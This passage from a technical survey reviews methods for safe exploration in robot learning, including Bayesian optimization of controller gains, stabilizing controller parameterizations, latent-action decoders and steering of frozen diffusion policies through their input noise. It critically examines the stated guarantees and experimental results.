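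SafeOpt can also miss the best controller. If gains from 1 to 3 and from 5 to 7 are safe but those in between are not, a search that starts at 2 will never reach 6. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) crosses such gaps by monitoring the robot's state during the trial. It first explores as SafeOpt does, recording every state the robot passes through safely and the parameters in use. These parameters serve as backups, since a controller that was safe from some state onwards will be safe from there again.

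The algorithm then tries parameters outside the safe set. At each measurement, it looks for a recorded state close enough to the current one that the backup stored with it would still work after the robot moves for one more time step. If it finds none, it immediately switches to the best available backup. If the trial finishes without a switch, the new parameters are safe and the algorithm can explore a new region.

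This requires a limit on how far the robot can move between measurements, which Sukhija and colleagues admit can be hard to estimate. It also works only for constraints that apply to each moment separately, such as distance from a wall. If a constraint instead limits a total over the whole trial, the parts before and after a rescue could each stay within the limit while their sum exceeds it.

On a real robot arm that had to follow a path near a wall, GoSafeOpt tuned three stiffness gains in 50 trials. It never broke the distance limit in three runs, and it found a better controller than the swarm version of SafeOpt. In one simulated task with 20 runs of 200 trials, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The roughly four failures in 4,000 trials all occurred during the ordinary SafeOpt phase, not the jumps. On a second task, a method that learns constraints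 but may violate them while learning performed about as well as GoSafeOpt, but it averaged more than 15 unsafe trials while GoSafeOpt had none.

Recent work applies similar confidence bounds to the robot's dynamics instead of its gains. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) runs only policies that are safe under every plausible model and collects data where the models disagree most. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) speeds up the Gaussian process and plans paths through the most uncertain states that still satisfy all constraints. Learning the dynamics avoids the limit on the number of gains, but the 2025 method still has to start in a known safe set.

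### Controllers that are stable for every parameter value

A designer can build the controller so that no parameter value violates a particular constraint, instead of checking parameters one at a time. Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021) do this for stability in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*. In a stable system, the effect of a disturbance dies out over time instead of growing.

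They assume a known linear model of the system and a simple controller that already stabilizes it. That controller keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and predicts each measurement from it. The difference between the actual and the predicted measurement, ỹ, is the surprise. The learned part Q responds only to surprises:

u = −K x̂ + Q(ỹ)

If the model is exact, the surprises come only from disturbances, sensor noise and errors in the initial estimate. The controller's actions do not affect them, because the estimate already takes those actions into account. Q therefore receives no feedback from its own output, and the system stays stable as long as Q itself is stable. Wang and colleagues also prove that every controller that makes the system stable in their sense can be written in this form, so the restriction rules out only controllers that do not.

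Q is a recurrent equilibrium network, a neural network with memory. A formula converts any real-valued parameters into weights that make this network stable. Adding noise of any size to the parameters therefore gives another stabilizing controller, whereas adding noise to an ordinary network's weights might not.

A system with one state variable shows the difference. Let x⁺ = 1.2x + u + d, so that x grows by 20% per step without control. An ordinary controller u = −kx is stable only if k lies between 0.2 and 2.2, and noise on k can push it outside that range. Suppose instead that K is fixed at 0.7, the estimate is fully corrected after each measurement, and Q(ỹ) = qỹ. A single disturbance of 1 moves x from 0 to 1, then to 1.2 + q, and after that x halves at every step whatever the value of q. The best choice is q = −1.2, which returns x to 0 one step after the disturbance moves it to 1.

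Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated, linearized cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, with ten random seeds. They trained the controller by random search, a close relative of evolution strategies, and it did better on the control objective than the alternatives. It also trained much faster than an earlier method that projects the weights back into a stable set after every update. With 140 neurons, one pass took 0.18 seconds, compared with 36.76 seconds for the earlier method. But each update of the random search used 800 simulated rollouts, so the method was not sample-efficient, even with the guarantee.

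Adding Gaussian noise to u would give a designer the likelihood of each action, conditional on the history of measurements. The noise would not destabilize the system, since it passes through the same stable loop as any other disturbance.

### What stability does not cover

In the one-variable example, the system is as stable with q = 10 as with any other value, but a disturbance of 1 drives x to 11.2 before x shrinks. If x had to stay below 5, the controller would break that limit on two steps in a row. Stability concerns long-term behaviour, so it does not prevent collisions, overshoot or wear along the way.

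It also does not limit the motor commands. In one of the cart-pole tasks, commands were supposed to stay within 2 units, but Wang and colleagues enforced this limit only through a penalty in the cost function, so the controller could briefly exceed it. A hard limit would undermine the proof. If the motor in the example cannot deliver more than 2 units, no controller can bring x back once it passes 10, because x then grows by more than 2 at each step.

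The guarantee also depends on the model being accurate. If x actually grows by 30% per step instead of 20%, the surprises start to depend on x, which brings back the feedback that the design had removed. With q = 10, x then grows by about 38% per step. The system remains stable for q between −10.7 and 3.3, so limiting how strongly Q can respond protects against moderate errors in the model. *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (2023) extends the approach to nonlinear systems and also maintains stability throughout training.

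Finally, someone has to supply the first stabilizing controller. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) studies the case where none is available. Identifying a system with n state variables takes at least n measurements, and an unstable system's state keeps growing in the meantime. A disturbance that grows 20% per step is about 6 times larger after 10 steps and about 80 million times larger after 100. The paper's method identifies only the unstable part of the system, which may have far fewer variables, and stabilizes that first.

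## Latent actions learned from demonstrations

The stabilizing controllers of Wang and colleagues require a model of the system. Engineers without such a model may still have recordings of people or older controllers operating the robot. A decoder trained on these recordings lets a policy explore among the actions usual in each state. This approach needs no formula for the constraint, but it can be relied on only if the recorded behaviour respected the constraint and the policy stays close to that behaviour.

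### Acting only through a decoder

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) consists of two networks that learn together. The encoder takes a state s and a recorded action a and outputs a Gaussian distribution over latents z. The decoder takes the state and a latent drawn from that distribution, and tries to reproduce the action. Training maximizes

E[log p(a|s, z)] − D_KL( q(z|s, a) ‖ p(z) )

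where q is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is the prior, usually a standard Gaussian. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's latents close to the prior, so that a latent drawn from the prior should decode to a plausible action. The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(a|s), the marginal likelihood, which is itself intractable.

*PLAS* (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2020) applies latent actions to offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset without trying out actions. Value estimates for actions missing from the data can be badly wrong, and a policy that maximizes these estimates will favour actions whose values are overestimated. PLAS therefore freezes the trained decoder and lets the policy output only the latent action z, with each coordinate kept within two standard deviations of the prior mean (−2 to 2). The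 aim is to keep the policy within the support of the data without limiting its KL divergence from the behaviour policy.

PLAS was tested on a real robot that had to slide its gripper along the edge of a cloth. The training data came from about 7,000 steps of an earlier training run and five expert episodes. PLAS performed about as well as the expert, while plain imitation of the same data failed.

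An optional layer adds a small correction to each decoded action, which lets the policy move a limited distance outside the support of the data. Zhou and colleagues tested it on recordings of half-trained simulated robots, with actions between −1 and 1. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, allowing corrections of up to 0.1 raised the score for the two-legged Walker2d from 44.6 to 66.9, but a limit of 0.5 lowered it to 39.2. For Hopper, a limit of 0.05 raised the score from 32.9 to 35.5, and a limit of 0.5 lowered it to 2.1. Better actions may therefore lie just outside the data, but the value estimates soon become unreliable farther out.

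Other decoders can take the CVAE's place, including diffusion policies and invertible networks.

### From latents to raw actions in SPAARS

A policy that acts only through a decoder can never be more precise than the decoder. Swaminathan and Hazra (2026), in *SPAARS*, try to avoid this limit by using the decoder for early exploration and then handing control to a policy that chooses raw actions. The training has four phases:

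1. A CVAE learns from recorded state-action pairs, in any order and without rewards. Its decoder is then frozen.
2. A latent policy explores through the decoder. SAC trains it, with a bonus for unfamiliar states. Alongside it, a raw-action policy learns to imitate the decoded actions by minimizing the squared error.
3. Once the bonus has levelled off and the imitation error is small, the robot executes a mixture, a = (1 − α)·Dec(s, z) + α·a_raw. The weight α rises from 0 to 1 on a schedule, and SAC now trains the raw policy.
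4. The raw policy acts alone and continues to learn.

A second version replaces the schedule with a gate. Several value networks score both proposed actions. The gate selects the raw action if its average score exceeds the latent action's by more than a margin m and the networks' scores for it vary by less than a threshold. Otherwise it selects the latent action, so the robot can still use the latent policy for long stretches of navigation after switching to the raw policy for precise movements.

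As with other frozen decoders, the likelihood of z is easy to compute but the likelihood of the decoded action is not. If z has fewer dimensions than a and the decoder is deterministic, the decoded actions lie on a lower-dimensional surface and have no ordinary density. By contrast, the raw policy's action likelihood is easy to compute.

### How much performance the decoder can cost

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a and then following the best latent policy. In some state, the best unrestricted policy would take an action a\*. Encoding and decoding a\* gives a slightly different action ã. The best latent policy chooses the decodable action with the highest Q, so its choice is at least as good as ã. If Q changes by at most L per unit of action, the loss from not being able to take a\* is at most

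Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, ã) ≤ L·‖a\* − ã‖

If the average distance between a\* and ã is at most ε, the average loss per step is at most Lε. A standard result, the performance difference lemma, says that the total gap is the discounted sum of these losses over the states that the unrestricted policy visits:

gap ≤ Lε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Lε / (1 − γ)

With L = 10, ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.2 per step and 20 in total. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100, so the decoder could reduce the return by up to a fifth of that. Swaminathan and Hazra say that well-trained CVAEs have an error below 0.1. With an error of 0.1, the bound would be 100, the same as the highest possible return, so it would not rule out any loss.

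The published proof defines Q by the best unrestricted policy, which does not fit the states it averages over, but the bound holds with the definition above. More practically, the paper measures ε on the recorded actions, while the derivation requires the error on the best actions. Assuming that the data covers near-optimal behaviour, as the paper does, may not be enough. Suppose that 99% of recorded actions are mediocre and reconstruct perfectly, while the best 1% have an error of 0.2. The root-mean-square error over the dataset is √(0.01 × 0.2²) = 0.02, which would again give a bound of 20. The error on the best actions is ten times larger, so the correct bound is 200.

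### Whether fewer dimensions mean less variance

Swaminathan and Hazra also argue that exploring over latents makes policy gradients less noisy. For a Gaussian policy with n dimensions and standard deviation σ in each, the squared length of the gradient of log π with respect to the mean is n/σ² on average. They conclude that exploring over k latent dimensions instead of d action dimensions multiplies the variance of the gradient by k/d, which is a quarter if k = 2 and d = 8.

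This assumes isotropic noise with the same σ in both spaces, but a unit in latent space has no fixed relation to a unit in action space. With k = 4, d = 8 and latent noise half as large as action noise, the same formula gives twice the variance instead of half. The argument also assumes that returns vary no more under latent noise than under action noise.

The latent space is not always smaller than the action space either. *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues) uses 12 latent dimensions in every task, including Hopper, which has only three motors, so k/d is 4 there. The claim also concerns the basic policy gradient, while SPAARS trains with SAC, which differentiates the value estimate instead. The experiments did not measure gradient variance, so the claim remains a plausible motivation rather than an explanation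 of the results.

### Results in the kitchen and on the walking tasks

In the kitchen-mixed task, a simulated robot arm must open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and flip a light switch. Here SPAARS replaces the CVAE with OPAL, an earlier method whose latents each represent a short sequence of actions. The baseline, SUPE (Skills from Unlabeled Prior data for Exploration), was designed for recordings without reward labels (Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration*).

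After 300,000 steps, SPAARS with the gate completed 82.5% of the four subtasks and SUPE completed 75%. SPAARS reached SUPE's final level in under 50,000 steps, while SUPE took about 250,000. However, SPAARS began at about 70% and SUPE at about 2.5%, because SPAARS started from a latent policy already trained on the recordings with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that uses reward labels. Swaminathan and Hazra attribute the fivefold speed-up entirely to this head start, so it is not evidence for the gate or the hand-over. In a medium-sized maze, the two methods did about equally well, at roughly 90%.

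The CVAE version, with the schedule, was tested on recordings of half-trained walking robots.

| Task | Offline IQL | SPAARS at the start of online training | SPAARS after 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 66.3 | about 55 | 92.7 ± 3.7 |
| Walker2d-medium | 78.3 | about 63 | 102.9 ± 9.4 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over three seeds. SPAARS clearly improved on its starting point, but it trained online for 300,000 steps, while the IQL baseline never interacted with the environment. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of latent exploration from that of any online training. A fairer test would give the same online training to a raw policy that had first imitated the data.

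### Does staying near the data keep behaviour safe?

Swaminathan and Hazra describe exploration through the decoder as safe by construction, but in their experiments they report returns and do not count violations. They infer safety from closeness to the demonstrations, provided the demonstrators' expected return stays above some minimum. That condition is too weak, because a good average return does not rule out occasional violations.

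Even perfectly safe demonstrations may not be enough. Suppose a robot must steer round a pillar. Half of the demonstrations steer left, at −0.5, and half steer right, at +0.5. Any value between −0.3 and 0.3 hits the pillar. A decoder might learn

a = 0.5·tanh(10z)

which gives values near −0.5 or +0.5 for most latents. But a continuous decoder that can output both values must also output everything in between. Here, latents between about −0.07 and 0.07 cause a collision, and 5.5% of draws from the prior fall in that range. Limiting z to between −0.25 and 0.25 makes matters worse, raising the share to 28%, because the dangerous latents are at the centre of the prior.

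Sequences of ordinary actions can also lead to unfamiliar states. If the data include some acceleration at every recorded speed, a policy can keep accelerating without leaving the support of the data until the car is going faster than any driver did. The decoder then has no training data for that speed.

In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) counted violations during online training. A simulated robot arm had to lift an object out of a container without touching it. They compared three methods: ordinary SAC; PARROT, which explores through a frozen decoder trained only on positive examples; and their own method, SAFER, which also learns from examples labelled unsafe. The table gives the average number of violations in 50,000 steps.

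| Task | SAC | PARROT | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 |
| 2 | 876 | 307 | 51 |
| 3 | 1,055 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 2,736 | 541 | 455 |
| 5 | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 |
| 6 | 756 | 932 | 7 |

PARROT greatly reduced violations in three tasks but tripled them in the first. SAC almost never succeeded at any task, so it may have touched the container less partly because it spent less time nearby. Still, the results show that a decoder trained on good behaviour does not reliably make exploration safer than action noise.

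SAFER trains its decoder to make safe actions likely and unsafe ones unlikely, using recent camera images to infer what is dangerous in the current scene. It also limits the latents to a range chosen so that at most 15% of the corresponding actions in the data are unsafe. Slack and colleagues prove that a range with no unsafe actions exists if the decoder is ideal, but the 1,707 violations in Task 5 show that a trained decoder can be far from ideal. The method also requires collecting labelled failures.

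### Adding a support limit or a cost

A decoder accepts any latent, including ones far from those it saw in training, so the policy stays near the data only if something limits z. Alles and colleagues learn a prior whose mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s) depend on the state. Their policy outputs a number u between −1 and 1 for each latent dimension, which becomes

z = μ(s) + c·σ(s)·u

With μ = 0.4, σ = 0.2 and c = 2, z must lie between 0 and 0.8. Like the range in PLAS, this bound limits support rather than KL divergence.

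Using simulated walking data, the researchers also trained a version without the limit. Its policy drifted to latents that were unlikely under the prior, its value estimates became far too high and its returns collapsed. Training also collapsed with c = 10, but varying c between 0.5 and 3 made little difference on most of the datasets. These experiments were offline and measured returns, not safety, but they show that the decoder alone does not keep a policy near the data. The published SPAARS algorithm includes no explicit limit on z, and its bonus for unfamiliar states could push the policy away from the prior. SUPE also drops an earlier method's penalty for straying from the prior, because the policy performed better without it.

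A support limit still treats harmful demonstrations as acceptable. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use recordings with a cost label at each step, and weight each action in the CVAE's training by

exp( λ(V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a)) )

Here Q_c is the expected future cost after the action, and V_c is the expected future cost from that state. With λ = 2, an action that lowers the expected cost by 1 counts 7.4 times as much as an average action, and one that raises it by 1 counts 0.14 times as much. Another network then searches for high-reward latents within a narrow range, usually −0.25 to 0.25 in each of 32 dimensions.

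This policy's average cost stayed below the limit in all 28 simulated driving and robot tasks. A more cautious version, which samples latents from the narrow range without seeking reward, exceeded the limit in one task, by 28%. Plain imitation of only the trajectories that had met the limit exceeded it in four tasks, in one of them with more than three times the allowed cost. Safe demonstrations were not always enough, and using the cost labels helped. These costs are averages over episodes, so single episodes may still have exceeded the limit.

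Koirala and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the expected cost can exceed its limit:

excess ≤ 2C / (1 − γ)² · ( √(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2) )

C is the largest cost of a single step. The bound assumes that the learned policy is within a KL divergence of ε₁ from the safe policy the CVAE represents, and that the safe policy is within ε₂ of the optimal one. With C = 1, γ = 0.99 and both divergences at 0.02, the bound on the excess is 4,000, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. To guarantee an excess below 1, both divergences would have to be around one billionth. The measured costs are therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

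Choosing the range of latents still involves a trade-off. In one driving task, a wider range gave the reward-seeking policy more reward but also more cost. Koirala and colleagues suggest that the policy may exploit errors in the decoder by finding latents whose actions earn reward but are unsafe or unlike the data.

### What the hand-over gives up

SPAARS eventually removes even the indirect protection of the decoder. Swaminathan and Hazra prove that, during the transition, the average distance between the executed action and the decoded action is at most

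α·√(imitation error)

If the mean squared imitation error is 0.0004 and α is 0.5, this is 0.01. But the proof assumes the raw policy from the end of the imitation phase, and SAC starts changing that policy as soon as the transition begins. The average also covers only states the latent policy visits.

Mixing can also create new violations. If the latent policy steers left round the pillar at −0.5 and the raw policy steers right at +0.5, an equal mixture goes straight into the pillar. The gate avoids this by choosing one action or the other, but it chooses by estimated reward, without checking any constraint. In the kitchen task, it allowed the raw action whenever the value networks' disagreement was below 10, although the highest possible return was 4. Unless the networks used a different scale, that threshold would rarely have stopped an unfamiliar action.

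On Hopper, the return dipped during the scheduled hand-over, then recovered. Since a fall ends the episode in this task, the dip may mean that the robot fell more often. Once α reaches 1, the raw policy can output any action the motors accept, and the demonstrations affect it only through what it learned from them earlier.

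## Steering a frozen diffusion policy through its input noise

Unlike SPAARS, which explores through a decoder at first and later discards it, diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL) keeps its decoder frozen throughout. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion policy as the decoder. Many robots that learn from demonstrations already run on such a policy, and DSRL improves their behaviour by choosing the policy's input noise, which is normally random.

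### From noise to action

Engineers train a diffusion policy by adding Gaussian noise to recorded actions and teaching a network to remove it. To act, the policy starts from pure noise w and removes noise in several steps, each conditioned on the current state s. A flow policy instead learns a velocity field that moves the noise towards an action. Both usually produce an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before it decides again.

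Some diffusion policies add fresh noise at every step. With the common DDIM sampling method they do not, and neither do flow policies, so the initial noise fully determines the action:

a = D(s, w)

Normally w comes from a standard Gaussian prior. D has the same role as the decoder of a variational autoencoder, except that w has as many dimensions as the action chunk.

Suppose that in some state the demonstrators' actions follow a Gaussian with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1. A perfect decoder for this state is a = 0.4 + 0.1w, where w is the input noise. Then w = 1 gives the action 0.5, and w = −1 gives 0.3.

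### Treating the noise as the action

DSRL trains another, much smaller policy that takes in the state and chooses w. The frozen decoder again counts as part of the environment, so almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the small policy. The algorithm must query the decoder but doesn't need to read or change the decoder's weights.

The simplest version, DSRL-SAC, applies SAC directly. Another version, DSRL-NA (for "noise aliasing"), exploits the fact that many noise vectors can lead to nearly the same action. It trains two value estimates, or critics:

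1. The action critic Q_A(s, a) learns from stored states, actions and rewards, as in ordinary off-policy learning.
2. The noise critic Q_W(s, w) learns to predict Q_A(s, D(s, w)) for noise drawn at random from the prior. This takes no robot time, because the decoder and the action critic supply the answer.
3. The small policy moves towards noise that the noise critic rates highly.

If w = 0.2 and w = 0.3 decode to almost the same action, the robot can learn the value of both by trying only one. The action critic can also learn from old recordings, which contain actions but no noise. On Square, a simulated assembly task, DSRL-SAC needed about twice as many samples as DSRL-NA.

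As in SPAARS, training uses the likelihood of the latent, here w, because that of the action is hard to compute. If the decoder is invertible, the density of the action is

p(a|s) = π(w|s) / |det ∂D/∂w|

In the one-dimensional example the derivative is 0.1, so the density of the action is ten times that of the noise. π0, a general-purpose robot policy with 3.3 billion weights, can output chunks of 50 actions with 32 numbers each. The density then depends on the determinant of a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix of derivatives, which changes with the state and noise vector. *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) says that such determinants are often intractable or require too much computation. If several noise vectors give the same action, one also has to find them all and add up their contributions.

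### How well steering works

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested DSRL on real robot arms. The table counts successful trials before and after training.

| Task | Base policy | After DSRL | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | 2/10 | 9/10 | about 40 |
| Turn on a toaster (π0) | 5/20 | 18/20 | 80 |
| Put a spoon on a plate (π0) | 15/20 | 19/20 | 65 |

On the cube task, the researchers compared DSRL with RLPD, a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws half of each training batch from demonstrations. RLPD had the ten demonstrations used to train the base policy and as many steps as DSRL, but it scored 0/10, even when a person stepped in to correct it. The improvements on the cube and toaster tasks are too large to be due to chance. The improvement on the spoon task could be due to chance, with 20 trials in each condition (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.18).

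All three runs used DSRL-SAC, so they are not evidence that the extra critic helps. The short training times also depend on π0's earlier training on over 10,000 hours of robot data.

In simulation, DSRL reached near-optimal performance with at least 5 to 10 times fewer samples than other reinforcement learning methods for diffusion policies, averaged over five seeds. It did less well when it had to learn from a fixed dataset, where it had the highest average score on four of ten tasks. On one task it raised the base policy's success rate from zero to 53%, but on two others the score stayed at zero. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance how much a given policy can improve.

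None of these experiments counted constraint violations. The case for safety depends on the decoder turning any noise the small policy picks into something a demonstrator might have done.

### Does every noise vector give a familiar action?

When discussing learning from fixed datasets, Wagenmaker and colleagues state that the decoder maps any noise to an action within the training distribution. Elsewhere they qualify this claim, saying that the match with the demonstrations holds only if the noise w is drawn from the standard Gaussian, and that the decoder may be unreliable for noise that was unlikely to occur in training.

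The more careful version is correct. Even the perfect decoder in the example turns w = 10 into an action of 1.4, ten standard deviations from the demonstrators' average. Values like w = 10 almost never come up in training, so a trained network's output there could be anything.

DSRL therefore limits each coordinate of the noise to between −b and b. For online learning, b is usually between 1 and 3, while for fixed datasets it is tuned for each task, between 0.5 and 1.5. The limit still allows unusual combinations of coordinates. A Gaussian vector with d coordinates nearly always has a length close to √d, which is 40 for the 1,600 coordinates of π0's noise, but a limit of b = 3 allows a vector with every coordinate at 3, which has a length of 120.

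For π0, the small policy chooses only 32 numbers and repeats them as the noise for every action in the chunk. Random noise would never show this pattern, yet the method worked. Unusual noise therefore does not always produce bad actions, though the prior gives no assurance that such noise will produce good ones.

In *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, Simsir and Oguz (2026) ran DSRL on HalfCheetah with a very loose limit on the noise, a magnitude of 100. Over three seeds, the chosen noise kept growing and performance fell. The original DSRL experiments used b = 1.5 on this task, so the result shows why the limit matters but does not refute the published method. One plausible cause is that the noise critic trains only on draws from the prior, so its ratings of much larger noise are extrapolations. Because the small policy is trained to choose highly rated noise, it will move towards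 any noise that the critic overrates.

Noise drawn from the prior can also lead the policy outside the demonstrated behaviour. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 such noise vectors for a task in which a robot has to get past obstacles. A few produced a route that was not in any demonstration.

Actions that resemble the training demonstrations can still be unsafe. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a benchmark that simulates damage to objects, includes a flow policy trained on 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations. DSRL steered this policy towards safer behaviour when the reward included damage signals. Without those signals, DSRL could just as well have steered it towards unsafe behaviour.

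### A budget for changing the noise

Simsir and Oguz propose a method called LP-DS, which replaces the limit on each coordinate with a budget for departing from the prior. It still draws random noise ε from the standard Gaussian, then adds a learned correction:

w = ε + Δ(s, ε)

Training maximizes the noise critic's rating of w subject to

E‖Δ(s, ε)‖² ≤ δ

where the average runs over stored states and over ε. To enforce this, the algorithm subtracts a penalty α(‖Δ‖² − δ) from the rating. The weight α rises whenever the average exceeds the budget and falls when it is below. The budget can therefore be exceeded for a while during training.

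The squared length comes from the KL divergence between the corrected noise and the prior. Let q be the distribution of w in one state, p the standard Gaussian, and J the matrix of derivatives of Δ with respect to ε. If the step from ε to w is invertible, the change-of-variables formula gives

log q(w) − log p(w) = ½‖Δ‖² + ε·Δ − log|det(I + J)|

A result called Stein's lemma says that the average of ε·Δ equals the average trace of J. The KL divergence is therefore

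D_KL(q ‖ p) = E[ ½‖Δ‖² + tr J − log|det(I + J)| ]

If Δ is the same for every ε, then J is zero, w is a Gaussian with a shifted mean, and the divergence is exactly ½‖Δ‖². If Δ varies only slowly with ε, the last two terms nearly cancel. That leaves the approximation

D_KL(q ‖ p) ≈ ½ E‖Δ‖² ≤ δ/2

Eyring and colleagues derived this for image generators, and LP-DS applies it to robots. Most LP-DS experiments use δ = 0.35, which corresponds to an average divergence of about 0.175.

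Even with the budget, LP-DS matched or beat DSRL on most of the simulated tasks when averaged over six seeds. On Walker2D it scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 4,000 for the best alternative. On a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, removing the penalty made training unstable, while removing only the hard limit on the noise did little harm. On a real arm, LP-DS raised successes from 18/40 to 33/40 in a pick-and-place task and from 11/20 to 17/20 in hanging up a mug. But Simsir and Oguz trained the steering for the arm entirely in simulation, so these results do not show how safely LP-DS explores on hardware.

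### How far a violation rate can rise

A small KL divergence limits how much more often the steered policy can break a constraint. A limit on the noise also limits the decoded actions, and it still holds if one records only whether each action breaks the constraint. If the base policy does so with probability v₀ in some state and the steered policy with probability v, then

v log(v/v₀) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − v₀)) ≤ D_KL(q ‖ p)

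Solving for v gives the highest possible violation rate.

| Base violation rate | Limit at a divergence of 0.175 | Limit at a divergence of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7% | 60% |
| 1% | 11% | 85% |
| 5% | 22% | 100% |
| 10% | 32% | 100% |

In a state with a divergence of 0.175, a base rate of 1% can therefore rise to at most about 11%. The actual increase may be much smaller. For example, a constant shift Δ with ‖Δ‖² = 0.35 has length 0.59 and raises a 1% rate to 4.1% in the worst direction.

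However, LP-DS limits only an average over states, so the shift can be much larger in some states. If Δ is zero in 95% of states and ‖Δ‖² is 7 in the rest, the average of ‖Δ‖² is still 0.35. The divergence in those few states is 3.5, which allows a violation rate of up to 85%. A constant shift with ‖Δ‖² = 7 in the worst direction would produce a rate of 63%. Those states may well include dangerous ones, since large corrections help most where the base policy performs badly.

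Divergences also add up over an episode. Twenty decisions at 0.175 each come to 3.5, so if the base policy breaks a constraint in 1% of such episodes, the steered policy could do so in up to 85%. In a toy experiment by Simsir and Oguz that illustrates this, the base policy moved to any of four equally good goals. With δ = 0.01 the steered policy still reached several of them, but with δ = 0.1 it settled on one. That budget allows a divergence of only about 0.05 per decision, but over the 20 steps of an episode this adds up to 1.0, which is enough to raise one goal's share from 25% to 91%.

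All of these figures also assume that the dropped terms, tr J − log|det(I + J)|, are negligible, which may be false. For example, if Δ moves every value of a single noise coordinate between −1 and 1 to exactly 0, the average squared change is 0.20, well within the budget, but 68% of draws now give the same value and the true KL divergence is infinite. If the base policy broke a constraint only when that coordinate was within 0.0125 of zero, its violation rate would jump from 1% to 68%.

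Eyring and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that Δ changes by at most L per unit of ε, with L below 1. They prove that the dropped terms then amount to at most

d(−log(1 − L) − L)

With L = 0.1, this is 0.15 for a policy with 28 noise coordinates and 8.6 for one with 1,600. Neither is negligible compared with a divergence of 0.175. LP-DS has no term that keeps L small, so the 11% is an estimate that assumes the correction varies slowly, not a guarantee.

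DSRL lacks even this approximate limit. Its small policy can converge to a single noise vector for each state, and its divergence from the prior then grows without bound, even if that vector is typical of the prior. Once the divergence exceeds log 100 (about 4.6), a violation rate of 1% can rise to 100%.

### Fixing the length of the noise

In *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026) also address growing noise, which they call norm explosion. They set the length of every noise vector to exactly √d, where d is the number of dimensions, both when they train the decoder and when they steer it, because nearly all Gaussian vectors in high dimensions have a length close to √d. The small policy can then choose only the direction of the noise vector.

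Ordinary Gaussian noise and noise cut off at −2 and 2 both led to much lower success rates than this approach on simulated manipulation tasks. Without a limit, the Gaussian noise grew during training, while the cut-off noise often got stuck at the boundary, where the gradient is close to zero.

Im and colleagues also object to DSRL's noise critic. A critic can predict values fairly well and still have the wrong gradient, and the small policy learns from the gradient. Their decoder produces an action in one step, so they can pass the action critic's gradient through it without a noise critic. Unlike DSRL, this requires access to the decoder's weights. On a real robot that learned from 50 demonstrations per task, their method had the highest success rate on all four tasks. In their own implementation, DSRL failed all 20 attempts to plug in a light bulb, which was worse than the unsteered policies.

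These policies learned from recorded data, so most of the experiments involved no risky exploration. Fixing the length of the noise vector also does not rule out unsafe directions. All directions are equally likely under the prior, but if 1% of them lead to a violation and earn more reward, a policy can learn to choose them every time.

### One noise vector for a whole task

Patil and colleagues search for a single noise vector, a "golden ticket", and use it for every decision, so there is no small policy to train. In the simplest version, the robot tries several random vectors for a few episodes each and keeps the best. Like evolution strategies, the search needs no action likelihoods.

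A fixed noise vector beat fresh random noise on 46 of 51 tasks. Some of the searches in simulation tried up to 5,000 vectors in 100 environments each, but on real robots 50 to 150 search episodes were enough.

| Real-robot task | Random noise | Best fixed vector | Search episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 80% | 98% | 150 |
| Assemble a piston | 60% | 88% | 61 |
| Pick up a banana | 50% | 68% | 50 |
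| Push a cup | 40% | 100% | 50 |

The search also did about as well as DSRL on three simulated tasks with π0. DSRL could not improve the policy when it had to choose all 1,600 noise coordinates, and worked only when it chose 32 and repeated them. Random search is less sensitive to the number of coordinates, because it depends on the share of random vectors that are good. On one of the π0 tasks, over half of the 200 vectors tried did better than the base policy.

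Some noise vectors work badly, and the robot has to try them to find out which. In the block-picking search, one vector drawn from the same prior as the others succeeded in only 2 of 50 episodes, although the base policy succeeded 80% of the time. The failures were missed grasps and probably harmless, but they show that a choice of noise can turn an occasional failure into a regular one. If the failure were a collision, the search would need to be able to stop such a trial early.

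### Collisions while a robot learns among pedestrians

*Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often DSRL failed while it was still learning. A simulated robot had to cross an area with 5 or 15 pedestrians, and an episode failed if the robot hit someone or took more than 30 seconds. The base policy had learned only from successful episodes. DSRL then trained for 5,000 episodes with each of five seeds, with noise limited to between −3 and 3.

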